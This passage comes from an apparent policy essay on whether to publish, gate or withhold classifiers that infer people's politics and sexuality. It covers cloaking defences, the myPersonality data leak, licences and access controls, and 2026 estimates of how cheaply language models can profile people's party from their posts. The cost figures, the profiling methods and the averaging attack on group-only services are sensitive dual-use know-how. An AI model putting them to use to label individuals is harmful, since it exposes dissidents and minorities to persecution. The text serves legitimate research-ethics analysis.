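People could also try to mislead the classifier themselves. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, tested this on 164,883 American Facebook users. They rebuilt the 2013 model, using data that Kosinski and his colleagues had shared, and assumed a company would target the 10 per cent of users who scored highest for a trait. Then, in a process they called cloaking, they removed each targeted user's most revealing Likes from the model's input, one at a time, until the user dropped out of the top 10 per cent.

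On average, people needed to cloak fewer than eight of the hundreds of Likes on their profiles to hide from the model. Hiding was harder for people whom the model had labelled correctly, because more of their Likes were evidence for the label. It became much harder for everyone when the company switched to another common type of model, which was slightly less accurate.

| Trait | Likes to cloak, everyone targeted | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Everyone targeted, after the company changes its model |
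|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| Gay man | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Dropping out of the top 10 per cent protects someone from an advertiser with a limited budget, but a government hunting for opponents could use a lower cutoff. About 60 per cent of the users in the party data were Democrats, so a Democrat just outside the top 10 per cent would still look very much like one.

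Cloaking also needs the cooperation of the company drawing the inferences, which would have to tell users which Likes led to an inference and then agree to ignore those Likes. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) note in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, the longer version of the study, that Facebook let users hide some categories of information from advertisers but gave them no detailed control over what it inferred.

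A defence that users can run themselves would not depend on the platform's goodwill. Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022), in *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, looked for one on Twitter. They first surveyed 1,143 American users about feminism, Hillary Clinton and atheism. Depending on the topic and the opinion, 10 to 32 per cent strongly wanted to keep their view private. People with moderate opinions usually cared more about keeping them private than people with extreme ones did.

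Most people would not know how to hide their views from a classifier. Waniek and colleagues trained one to detect users' stances and selected 54 of the words and accounts that were most predictive. When they asked participants which side each one indicated, more than half answered correctly for only 20. For example, the classifier treated the word "god" as a sign that the writer supported atheism, presumably because atheists often argue about God. About 76 per cent of participants thought it indicated the opposite, according to *Supplementary materials for Hiding opinions from machine learning*. An atheist trying to hide their views might therefore add more religious words and become easier to detect.

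Waniek and colleagues therefore proposed software that would recommend changes to a user's profile. They proved that finding the best set of changes is too hard to compute in general, even against one simple type of classifier, so the software looks for good changes rather than the best ones. It can recommend unfollowing accounts that reveal the user's attitude or following accounts that suggest the opposite one. For instance, a person hiding opposition to feminism might follow some feminist accounts. They report that adding misleading signals worked against state-of-the-art classifiers, without the user needing to know which classifier is in use.

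This has a social drawback, because friends and employers can also see whom a person follows. It also gives little protection against the platform, which can keep a record of what a user has deleted. The classifiers in the experiment relied on the accounts and websites that people followed or mentioned. A language model that reads the posts themselves, like the one Rostami and colleagues used on Bluesky, would probably be less affected by a few extra follows.

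Faces are even harder to disguise. Kosinski told Simmons that a mask would only make the software rely on the eyes and forehead, and that if liberals all began wearing cowboy hats, it would soon learn to ignore the hats. Kosinski and Wang doubt that even the best privacy laws can protect everyone, and conclude that the safety of gay people depends on human rights and a tolerant society. The purpose of the warning is then to persuade voters and lawmakers to protect people, rather than to help individuals hide. That aim is reasonable in a democracy, but less so in a country that jails gay people or dissidents, because the lawmakers there are the threat.

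### How much of the tool is in the paper

Withholding a classifier achieves little if readers can easily rebuild it from the paper. Kosinski's 2021 paper names the free software that turns faces into numbers, specifies how to crop the photographs, and reports that three ways of comparing the numbers worked about equally well, so a simple one is enough. Kosinski also released the code and the data, without the photographs. Omitting the photographs helps protect the participants, but this kind of classifier learns from the numbers, so a dataset that paired those numbers with political labels would be enough to train one.

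Without such a dataset, the reader has to find a large collection of photographs of people whose politics are known. These people need not belong to the population that the reader wants to search. A classifier that Kosinski trained on American dating profiles was 71 per cent accurate on American Facebook pictures, 68 per cent on Canadian dating profiles and 67 per cent on British ones. A government with identity photographs and a list of party members already has the data it needs, but a lone harasser probably does not. Withholding the dataset therefore protects better against individuals than against states, which can do more harm.

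When a classifier consists of instructions to a language model, publishing the definitions of "for", "against" and "neutral" reveals most of it, so there may be almost nothing left to withhold. Researchers could leave out the definitions, but then readers would not know what the results meant. For example, if people were counted as against data centres because they shared a news report, readers need to know that.

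Leaving out the method would also make the warning less believable. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign dismissed the 2017 study as junk. The finding became more credible when two other teams, one of them Leuner's in 2019, reproduced it with their own photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could propose another explanation because Wang and Kosinski had published their average faces and described how they measured accuracy. If Wang and Kosinski had announced only that such classification was possible, people at risk would have had little reason to believe them, and lawmakers would have had little reason to act. The private briefings Kosinski describes avoid advertising the method and let specialists question the evidence, but most people at risk will never hear about that evidence.

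## The case for restricting access or withholding

Advocates of restriction argue that the people a classifier labels could be harmed most by its release but have the least say in whether it is released. Some would share the data, prompts or weights only with users who accept conditions. Others think researchers should not build certain classifiers at all.

### Consent and who bears the harm

Researchers can't get permission from everyone on whom a stranger might later use a classifier, even if they ask the people whose data train it. The 2013 study of Facebook Likes, for example, used data from myPersonality, a personality quiz on Facebook. According to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015, updated 2018), users who wanted to donate their Facebook data had to accept a consent statement and then confirm their choice in a second window. About 40 per cent did so. But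 a model trained on those donations could score anyone whose Likes were visible, including people who had refused to take part. Kosinski and his co-authors warned in 2013 that others could do this to large numbers of people "without obtaining their individual consent and without them noticing".

Someone who posts a joke about a minister has not obviously agreed to let software combine it with ten years of their other remarks and infer a view they never stated. Posting publicly can be taken as consent to being read. A journalist can quote a public post without asking, and a historian can count how many newspapers supported a war. Lack of consent is therefore a much stronger objection to labelling named people than to measuring what a population thinks.

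Advocates of restriction also point out that the people who benefit from a release are not the people it harms. Researchers who publish a popular classifier gain citations, while someone it labels may lose a job or go to prison. Even honest researchers may underestimate risks to other people. However, withholding a tool also harms others, such as colleagues who cannot check the results. The argument therefore supports giving outsiders a say in the decision, but it doesn't show that withholding is always right.

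### Why a release is hard to undo

Researchers have a reason to wait when the risks of releasing a classifier are unclear. They can publish it later, but once they release it, they can't delete the copies that strangers have downloaded.

*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) describes how OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that could write news articles. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version because it feared people would use the larger ones for propaganda. It released those in stages over nine months while it studied the social effects with other organisations. They found little evidence of misuse, and OpenAI published the largest version in November. Leins and colleagues praise the effort but note that many institutions could not afford it.

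Waiting to see whether people misuse a model would probably reveal less about an attitude classifier than about a model that generates propaganda. Propaganda has to reach the public to work, so outsiders have a chance of finding it. But a police force that uses a classifier to list government critics can keep the list secret.

Published data can also remain in circulation after the facts change. Leins and colleagues discuss a collection of Chinese court cases whose compilers had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and other identifying details. If new evidence cleared a defendant, old copies of the data would still imply guilt. A dataset of people's opinions can likewise preserve views they have abandoned and posts they have deleted.

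The law may also change. In *Fast Few shot Self-attentive Semi-supervised Political Inclination Prediction*, Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2022) present a classifier that predicts which party a Twitter user supports. They warn that knowing many users' politics could expose them to harm after a "sudden regime change".

Their results suggest that old posts would still be useful to a new regime. They classified 2,893 users in India twice, once from tweets written before 2017 and once from tweets written after 2018, and the two predictions matched for 91 per cent of users. Some of this agreement may come from the classifier making the same mistake twice, but a person who stopped posting about politics on the day of a coup would still have left years of posts to classify.

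This argument applies better to datasets than to classifiers. The tweets would exist whether or not anyone released a classifier, and a future government may have better software of its own. A published dataset that links opinions to identifiable people is more dangerous, because it preserves evidence that those people could otherwise have deleted.

### Classifiers that researchers should not build

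Leins and colleagues raise a stronger objection, which no condition on access would resolve. They examine a paper from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. Its authors trained a model on real Chinese cases to predict the charges against a defendant and the prison term for each charge, and suggested that judges could use it to check other judges' decisions.

The main worry was the model's intended use. Leins and colleagues ask how much weight judges would give its predictions, and whether it had learned biases that would make sentencing less fair. They consider it arguable that decisions about human freedom, and potentially life and death, need more consideration than an algorithm can give, so such systems "should not be used at all".

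Their case concerns prison terms, but the reasoning also applies to attitude classifiers. Researchers can try to keep a tool away from people who would misuse it, but if the danger comes from the intended use, a customer who obeys every condition still does harm. This is true of a tool commissioned to find dissidents, but not of one that tracks support for vaccination by region.

Other tools are harder to judge, such as the identity-fusion classifier that Wright and colleagues recommend to social media companies. It is meant to help the companies identify potentially violent users and prevent attacks. Whether that use is acceptable depends on what the companies do to the people they identify and how many of those people are harmless.

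A published reply, *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021), calls the question that Leins and colleagues raised vital but warns against moralism. Its authors worry that researchers will base decisions about what is off limits on ad hoc moral intuitions that others do not share. They want the field to work from more general principles and to consider academic freedom and differences in norms.

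Researchers disagree about this. In a survey that Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of language-technology professionals said it was unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. But for *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) asked 23 researchers who work on text-writing software whether any topics in their field were ethically or legally out of bounds, and only seven said yes. Their examples included military applications and persuasive text for manipulation, and van Miltenburg thought there could be good reasons to study even these. With so few respondents, van Miltenburg's survey mainly shows that a consensus is unlikely.

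Kaffee and colleagues also summarise practical objections to banning research. Nobody can enforce a ban internationally, laws go out of date, and it is hard to predict which findings will have harmful uses. The critics they cite would ban the misuse instead. These are good objections to a legal ban, but they apply less to a researcher who decides not to build something, since that decision needs no enforcement. The main drawback is that the public may not learn what the technology can do.

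It is also unclear who should decide. Leins and colleagues doubt that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. They suggest that releases of code and models could come with a structured risk assessment and, where there is a risk, a plan for managing it.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

The lightest restriction is a licence, which leaves the files public but limits what people may do with them. Becker and colleagues chose this for DimStance, their collection of 7,365 texts in five languages, rated for how strongly each favours or opposes its targets. They "strictly prohibit" commercial and government use.

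The prohibition may stop a company whose lawyers read the terms, or a government department that follows the rules, but it won't stop a secret police force. As worded in the paper, it applies only to those acting for a business or a government, so it doesn't cover a private harasser.

It is also unclear what counts as government use, because academic and government work can overlap closely. One of the researchers thanks the criminal police office of a German state for its support, and another works at the National Research Council Canada, a government body. Neither fact shows that anyone broke the terms. But a public agency that wanted to study attitudes to environmental policy could reasonably conclude that it may not use these resources. That would be a loss for work in Swahili or Nigerian Pidgin, which Becker and colleagues say lack even basic resources of this kind.

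The researchers would probably not notice a serious breach. Someone could train a classifier on the data, run it on a private computer and produce a list of names, and the list would not show where the training data came from. The researchers would have to rely on a leak or a whistleblower to learn of it. They would then need a court willing to act, which is unlikely if the offender is the government that controls the court.

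A licence that restricts use takes little effort to add, and it gives cautious organisations a reason to refuse a bad project. It works best on people who have money or a reputation to lose.

Kaffee and colleagues mention a technical alternative, in which developers design a language model to block particular tasks. This may suit a general model that can do thousands of things, but it would not help much with an attitude classifier, because a pollster and a persecutor both need it to label people by attitude.

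### Access for approved applicants

A stricter option is to make people apply for access. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did this with data for giving language models a political slant. They needed models with known slants to calibrate a test they were developing for bias in language models, so they trained versions of ChatGPT and of Llama, a model that anyone can download, to answer like American liberals or conservatives.

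The project measures the politics of software rather than of people, but someone could obviously misuse its training data to make a propaganda tool. The ordinary version of ChatGPT avoided taking a side on about 93 per cent of the test statements, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for the liberal and conservative versions trained on the data.

Wachter and colleagues planned to make their code and test statements public but did not release the slanted models. People who want the training data must give contact details and accept an ethics policy and a licence. The researchers review every request by hand and may limit access to "selected affiliations".

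Requiring people to apply for access to a classifier should stop anonymous troublemakers and people with no plausible research purpose. It may not stop a government that can apply through a university. Once an applicant has a copy, the researchers who shared it also depend on that person to obey the rules and keep the data safe.

Independent researchers and staff at little-known universities may find it harder to get approval, although they are among those open release is supposed to help. The restriction also makes the results harder to check. The test measures each model against the slanted ones, so repeating the calibration requires either those models or the data used to make them.

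Somebody also has to keep reviewing applications. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the myPersonality data in April 2018, by which time their system for controlling access had already failed. They said that vetting projects, answering enquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

### How the myPersonality data became exposed

David Stillwell launched the quiz in 2007, while a graduate student, and Kosinski joined the project in 2009. They closed the app in 2012 but continued to share the data with other researchers. A presentation on the University of Cambridge (2018) website lists users' Likes, status updates and profile information, including their political views, religion and sexuality. Researchers can train an attitude classifier on data like these, and some of the fields already state the person's attitude.

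The project removed users' names and limited access to registered researchers. According to VICE News' *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook users was available online*, which summarises a *New Scientist* investigation, 280 people from 150 institutions had access, including employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. All had to agree not to identify the users.

Then the login details of one of these people ended up on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Stillwell and Kosinski write that a professor at an American university had put the details in a file meant for students. VICE News reports that the professor gave the login to students, who posted it. ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'* adds that the students were on a course about analysing Facebook data, and that anyone could find the login with a simple Google search.

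The login was online for about four years. Stillwell and Kosinski say they closed the account after somebody told them about it in April 2018. *New Scientist* published its investigation in May. Anyone who used the login could have kept a copy of the data after the account closed, though the password's publication does not prove that a stranger used it.

By then, Facebook was reviewing thousands of apps after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. It suspended myPersonality on 7 April, according to *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout* (Fleishman, 2018). The BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* (2018) dates the suspension to May, but VICE News also gives 7 April and quotes a Facebook executive saying in May that it had happened a month earlier.

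Facebook banned the app permanently on 22 August. Writing for the company in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) said that the project had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Stillwell told Fleishman that users had repeatedly given all the necessary consents and that the ban was "purely for PR reasons", since the app had been out of use since 2012. He declined to say whether he had refused the audit. Users who agreed to share their data with researchers had not agreed to have the password made public, so their consent does not answer the complaint about security.

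News reports gave different figures for how many people were affected, partly because the figures measured different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data on 3.1 Million Facebook Users Exposed Through App* has the most detailed breakdown of what *New Scientist* found.

| Number of people | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | Took a myPersonality questionnaire | Stillwell and Kosinski |
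| About 2.4 million | Agreed to donate Facebook data, on the project's own estimate of 40 per cent | Fleishman |
| 4.3 million | Had details such as age, gender and relationship status in the data | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 3.1 million | Had personality scores in the data | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Over 150,000 | Had status updates in the data | Infosecurity Magazine |
| About 4 million | Would receive a warning from Facebook | Archibong |

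Removing names gave these people limited protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a privacy researcher at Imperial College London, told *New Scientist* that a dataset with enough attributes is extremely hard to anonymise. Somebody who knew a colleague's age, town and relationship status might find only a few matching entries, and could then identify the right one from a familiar status update.

Stillwell and Kosinski say this was the only such incident in nine years of sharing. That is a good record for the individual researchers, but a system with hundreds of users can fail even if nearly all of them are careful. If each of 280 users independently had a 1-in-280 chance of exposing their login, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. With 28 users, it would be about 10 per cent.

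The leak was also hard to detect, because a stranger with the professor's password would have looked like the professor. Giving students separate accounts and making passwords expire each term would have helped. A safer system would have kept the data on the project's own computers and let researchers take away only their results.

The myPersonality project also had to trust approved users to delete data when told to. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge academic who later supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, had access to the project's data for academic work in 2013 and 2014. Stillwell and Kosinski write that in 2014 he offered to pay for access for his work with the consultancy, and they refused. He was told to delete his copy of the data, and he assured the university that he had done so and had never used the data for that work. The refusal shows that vetting can work, but the project had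 no way to confirm the deletion. VICE News describes Kogan as one of the app's developers, which conflicts with Stillwell and Kosinski's account.

Cambridge said that the app had not gone through the university's ethical approval process when it was created because Stillwell had not yet joined the university, according to Help Net Security's *Careless researchers expose millions of Facebook users’ sensitive data*. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, later said that it would audit the Cambridge centre where he worked.

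### A service that gives only group figures

Researchers can avoid handing over files by running the classifier themselves and answering questions about groups. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend that any service built on a tool like theirs report only aggregate statistics. In one test, they estimated the share of Twitter users in each Indian state who leaned towards the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. The estimates correlated with the party's 2019 vote share at 0.52. A journalist could use those figures without seeing how any individual was labelled.

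A service that gives approved users only averages stops a harasser who wants names, and leaves those users no personal data to leak. Whoever runs the service can still get individual labels, because the software has to label each person before it can calculate the average. A government with power over the operator could demand those labels.

A user might also get a label on one person by comparing two answers. If a service accepts any list of at least 100 accounts, someone could submit 100 strangers, learn that the classifier labels 60 per cent of them supporters of a party, then add a neighbour's account and submit the list again. The figure will rise to 60.4 per cent if the classifier labels the neighbour a supporter and fall to 59.4 per cent if it doesn't. The operator can make this harder by choosing the groups itself, rounding the figures or refusing lists that overlap too much.

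Another risk is that users could copy a hosted attitude classifier by collecting its labels for individual texts and training their own model on them. Oded's small classifier of Reddit comments, trained on a commercial language model's labels, came fairly close to that model's accuracy. A service that gives only group figures is harder to copy, because each figure reveals much less about how the classifier treats any one text.

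An operator who runs the classifier as a hosted service has a better chance of noticing abuse than someone who publishes its files. The operator can record every request and look for a user who keeps submitting nearly identical lists. But the service needs money and staff for as long as people rely on it, and users have to trust the operator with the subjects of their research.

Honest researchers also can no longer examine individual mistakes, such as sarcastic posts classified by their literal meaning. They would have had to ask the operator to check whether users' predicted politics stayed stable over time, as they did, because that analysis required two labels for each person.

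### Code without weights

Some researchers publish the code that trains a classifier but withhold the trained weights. This stops people who cannot program or who lack suitable training data from using the classifier. It works only if the weights are hard to reproduce.

A stranger with the code for Wachter and colleagues' slanted models would still have to write or collect partisan texts. Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs much less work because it finds its own training examples. It collects people who follow or retweet each party's official account, removes those who follow both parties, and treats the rest as supporters of the party they follow.

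This method distinguished Democrats from Republicans among American users with 93.7 per cent accuracy, without any hand-labelled training examples. The test group included politicians and people who followed them, so the method would probably do worse on people less interested in politics. Training took less than an hour on specialised processors. If the researchers published the code but withheld the weights, someone with similar equipment and access to Twitter data could soon train their own classifier.

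The researchers said they intended to publish their code for collecting data and making predictions once a journal or conference accepted their paper. This fits badly with their advice that services should report only group figures. Anyone who runs the code on their own computer can print a label beside every name, and the researchers would have no way of knowing.

Honest researchers can still use the code to see how the classifier works, look for errors and adapt it to another country. But if they retrain it on newly collected tweets, they may get different labels, so they cannot be sure of reproducing the original result.

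Keeping back weights achieves little for a prompted classifier, whose instructions are usually part of the code.

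## Could a determined actor rebuild the classifier?

How much a restriction protects people depends on who wants the classifier. Supporters of open release often object that restrictions protect nobody, because a determined actor could rebuild the classifier anyway. This is largely true of state agencies and large companies, since by 2026 anyone who can write a short program can have a general language model label posts for about 25 cents per thousand. Withholding a trained classifier can still hinder people who could use a finished tool but not assemble one, and it sometimes delays those who could.

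### Who gains from a release

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the same knowledge even if the researchers published nothing. The attacker might discover it independently, learn it from other attackers, or read it in another paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not use the last possibility to excuse their own decision to publish, but their argument is moral rather than factual.

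The harm from a release also depends on whether attackers can find the research, understand it and have whatever else the misuse requires. For example, a paper on detecting opposition to a war is of little use to someone who cannot collect the posts of the people they want to label.

Together, these two conditions mean that a release most helps people who can use a tool but can't make one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 groups want a list of people who oppose a policy. Ten could build a classifier themselves, and 30, including those ten, could run a downloaded one. Publishing the weights gives 20 more groups a working classifier. If cheap language models raise the number that can build their own from ten to 25, publishing the same weights helps only five more. But if the researchers also put up a website where users type in an account name, perhaps 90 groups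 could use it, and the release would help 65.

Scientific insights, code and weights each help a different group of attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new scientific insight to help highly skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts can rewrite it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

They also warn against judging a release by its most capable potential abuser. A state may employ people who could do the research themselves. Many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, so even if a state could rebuild the classifier, most others may be unable to, however determined they are.

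Publication can also help defenders. When researchers disclose a flaw in software, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Attitude classifiers exploit people's habit of giving their opinions in public, and the methods described earlier for hiding from them only partly work. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

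### Six steps applied to an invented classifier

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The method was designed for large general-purpose models with downloadable weights, but it also suits a classifier.

In a hypothetical case, a government plans a dam that would flood 12 villages. Researchers have trained a classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled posts to detect opposition to the dam, and are considering whether to publish the weights. The table shows the six steps applied to three possible abusers.

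| Step | Interior ministry | Dam-building company | Harassment group of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Lists opponents to question or arrest; has analysts, money and power to demand data | Rejects job applicants who oppose the dam; can hire a contractor | Threatens opponents online; has no budget and perhaps one hobby programmer |
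| 2. Existing risk: what can they do without the release? | Read posts, pay informers, buy monitoring software | Read applicants' posts by hand | Search for the dam's name and attack the people they find |
| 3. Existing defences: what stops them now? | Little, if the courts are weak | Employment law and fear of scandal | Account suspensions, limits on bulk collection of posts, the police |
| 4. Marginal risk: what does the release add? | Little, since staff can prompt a language model or train a classifier | Some: it saves a contractor's time and comes with an accuracy figure | Little from bare weights, much more from a ready-made website |
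| 5. Ease of defence: could anyone counter the added risk? | Hardly | Yes, if applicants or regulators can inspect the hiring process | Partly, though a suspended member can open a new account |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | The ministry has competent staff | Managers care whether the tool works | No member can connect a language model to a collection of posts |

The ministry could do the most harm, but the release helps it least. A convenient tool might considerably increase what the harassment group can do, though the group could do less harm than the ministry. A provincial police station with no programmers could be the worst case, because it has the power to arrest people and would gain a lot from a finished tool.

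Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the case of software that finds security flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable added risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, but open models let non-experts produce them easily, and incidents had already occurred.

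The second case shows how a classifier can add to what a skilled person could already do by hand. Anyone can read a neighbour's posts and guess what the neighbour thinks of the dam, but a classifier does this for 10,000 neighbours overnight. A general language model can do that too, so researchers have to compare the classifier with a language model as well as with reading by hand. They can also compare open release with gated access, in which case publishing the weights adds every user they would have turned down.

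Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their six-step method and found that six of the studies did not complete every step. They also point out that the method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

Small risks also add up. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each one looks acceptable. In the dam example, one team might publish the labelled posts, another a program for collecting new ones, and a third a web page for running classifiers. Each release would add little to what was already available, but together they would give the harassment group a complete tool.

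### Party labels without training

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on rebuilding the classifier. It tested whether general language models, with no training for the task, could tell Democrats from Republicans by their posts.

Lee and colleagues used two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 users of the debating website Debate.org (1,735 Democrats and 1,776 Republicans) who had stated their party on their profiles and had written 22,265 arguments on subjects from politics to music. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a forum for Democrats and half from one for conservatives, whose comments there had received more upvotes than downvotes on average. The researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, left out those from the two partisan forums, and combined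 each person's comments in each remaining forum into a single text.

The Reddit users had not stated a party, so five of the researchers checked the method by guessing the commenter's party for 50 comments from the partisan forums. The majority guess matched the forum's party for 92 per cent of the comments.

The models were GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. For each text, the model answered "Republican" or "Democratic" and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues then combined the answers into one label per person. The simplest method was to take the most common answer, but counting only the answers with the highest confidence ratings usually worked better.

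For comparison, five standard kinds of classifier were trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, in rotation until every part had been tested. The table gives F1 scores for political and non-political texts together. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, one person, most common answer | 0.674 | 0.676 |
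| GPT-4o, one person, most confident answers | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| Llama, one text | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| Llama, one person, most common answer | 0.646 | 0.548 |
| Llama, one person, most confident answers | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Best trained classifier, one text | 0.615 | 0.585 |
| Best trained classifier, one person | 0.574 | 0.631 |

GPT-4o beat the best trained classifier on both websites, for single texts and for people. Llama's results were mixed. On Reddit, it did worse than the best trained classifier for single texts, and for people when both methods used the most common answer. It beat the trained classifier there only when Lee and colleagues used its confidence ratings, which the trained classifiers did not provide.

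The scores for people were higher in the main analysis than in the comparison with trained classifiers, probably because the comparison scored only a fifth of the data at a time, which left fewer texts per person. On Reddit, using only non-political texts, GPT-4o reached 0.799 in the main analysis and 0.689 in the comparison.

People revealed their party even when they were discussing something else. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on arguments about religion, almost as high as its 0.750 on arguments about politics. Sport, music and fashion were less revealing. A stranger may therefore still be able to infer the party of someone who avoids political arguments online.

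These results show that a prompt can replace a simple trained classifier, but not necessarily the best one a research group might release. The trained classifiers used word counts or ready-made numerical summaries of each text. Lee and colleagues did not train a language model further on the labelled examples, which would have produced a stronger classifier.

The task was also easier than finding opponents of a policy in a general population. Everyone in the data was a Democrat or a Republican, in nearly equal numbers, and had publicly signaled their party. Lee and colleagues also note that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the models were trained on, so part of the models' success may have come from patterns already in that data.

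Still, an attacker needs very little to repeat the method. Lee and colleagues published their prompts, code and anonymised data, arguing that public awareness of the risk outweighed the danger. Similar prompts are easy to find elsewhere. An appendix to *Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of language models that choose which posts to show people, includes a prompt of about a dozen lines for inferring a user's political leaning, gender and minority status. The commercial model, GPT-4o, gave answers in the required format for 96 per cent of the Debate.org texts and 97 per cent of the Reddit texts, so it must rarely have refused.

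### What rebuilding costs in 2026

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) tested nine newer models in May 2026 on 34 political science tasks, including judging the stance and tone of texts. Five could be downloaded and run on a single MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory.

The best commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average F1 score of 0.668, and the best downloadable one, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.648. On the simplest tasks, which had about two labels and short instructions, the best models of each kind scored almost the same. Having downloadable models this close in performance weakens one safeguard, because a company can block a customer who uses its model to list dissidents but cannot see what people do with a model on their own laptops.

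Labelling all 16,425 texts cost about $4 with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano and $71 with gpt-5.5, whose average score was only 0.028 higher. At those rates, labelling 10,000 people from 50 posts each would cost about $120 with gpt-5.4-nano or $2,200 with gpt-5.5, if the posts and instructions were of similar length. Gemma 4 26B, a faster downloadable model, would take about five days to do the same job on the MacBook, and the only costs would be the computer and electricity.

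Rebuilding the classifier also takes little labour. Oded is the only author of the Israel-Gaza study, and labelling the 1,057 comments by hand would have taken about nine hours at 30 seconds each. Oded puts the cost of running the finished classifier at under 25 cents per 1,000 comments, or less than $700 for all 2.7 million. The method also worked on another subject: with a new prompt, the language model labelled tweets as for Donald Trump, against him or neither with 92 per cent accuracy.

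Collecting enough of a person's posts can be harder than labelling the person. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could tell if users of an old American political forum were on the left or the right. Given a single post, the models were correct 34 to 42.5 per cent of the time. When they also had a summary of the user's earlier posts, accuracy rose to between 53.5 and 74 per cent.

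The low scores for single posts are odd, because guessing between left and right should score about 50 per cent. The researchers may have counted answers such as "unknown" as mistakes. Even so, the improvement suggests that an attacker gains a lot from a person's posting history. In a separate test, Sucu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 posts chosen for their political content worked nearly as well as a larger number.

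An attacker who starts with names must also find the right accounts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a program that takes a few details, typically a person's name and employer or university, and searches the web to assemble a profile. Each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3, so profiling 200 people would cost less than $600. More than 90 per cent of the facts the program reported were correct. The study concerned personal facts rather than opinions, but the same kind of search could connect a name to the posts that a classifier needs.

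The ministry and the company in the dam example could easily afford these sums. The harassment group probably could too, but it lacks someone who can collect the posts and connect them to a model. AI coding tools make that work easier, so the number of actors who benefit from released weights is probably shrinking.

### Four attempts to rebuild something

In four earlier cases, rebuilding a withheld tool took from a few months to several years. These cases are not a fair sample, because people notice when someone rebuilds such a tool but rarely hear about those who gave up.

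#### The face study

In *A Replication Study* (2018), Leuner, a master's student in South Africa, repeated the 2017 study that predicted sexual orientation from photographs. Leuner downloaded about 500,000 photographs from three dating websites and kept 20,910 after automatic filtering and inspection by hand. A classifier built with the original method picked out the gay person in 68 per cent of male pairs and 77 per cent of female pairs, compared with 81 and 71 per cent in the original study.

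Leuner finished the thesis about 14 months after the first paper appeared, without its authors' photographs or classifier. Most of the extra work was collecting and checking photographs. This is good evidence that withholding the tool provides little protection once the method is public. But Leuner might not have thought of the method without the paper, so publishing it may still have made a difference.

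#### GPT-2

In August 2019, six months into OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI released the original about three months later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. In their announcement, Gokaslan and Cohen said the computing cost about $50,000.

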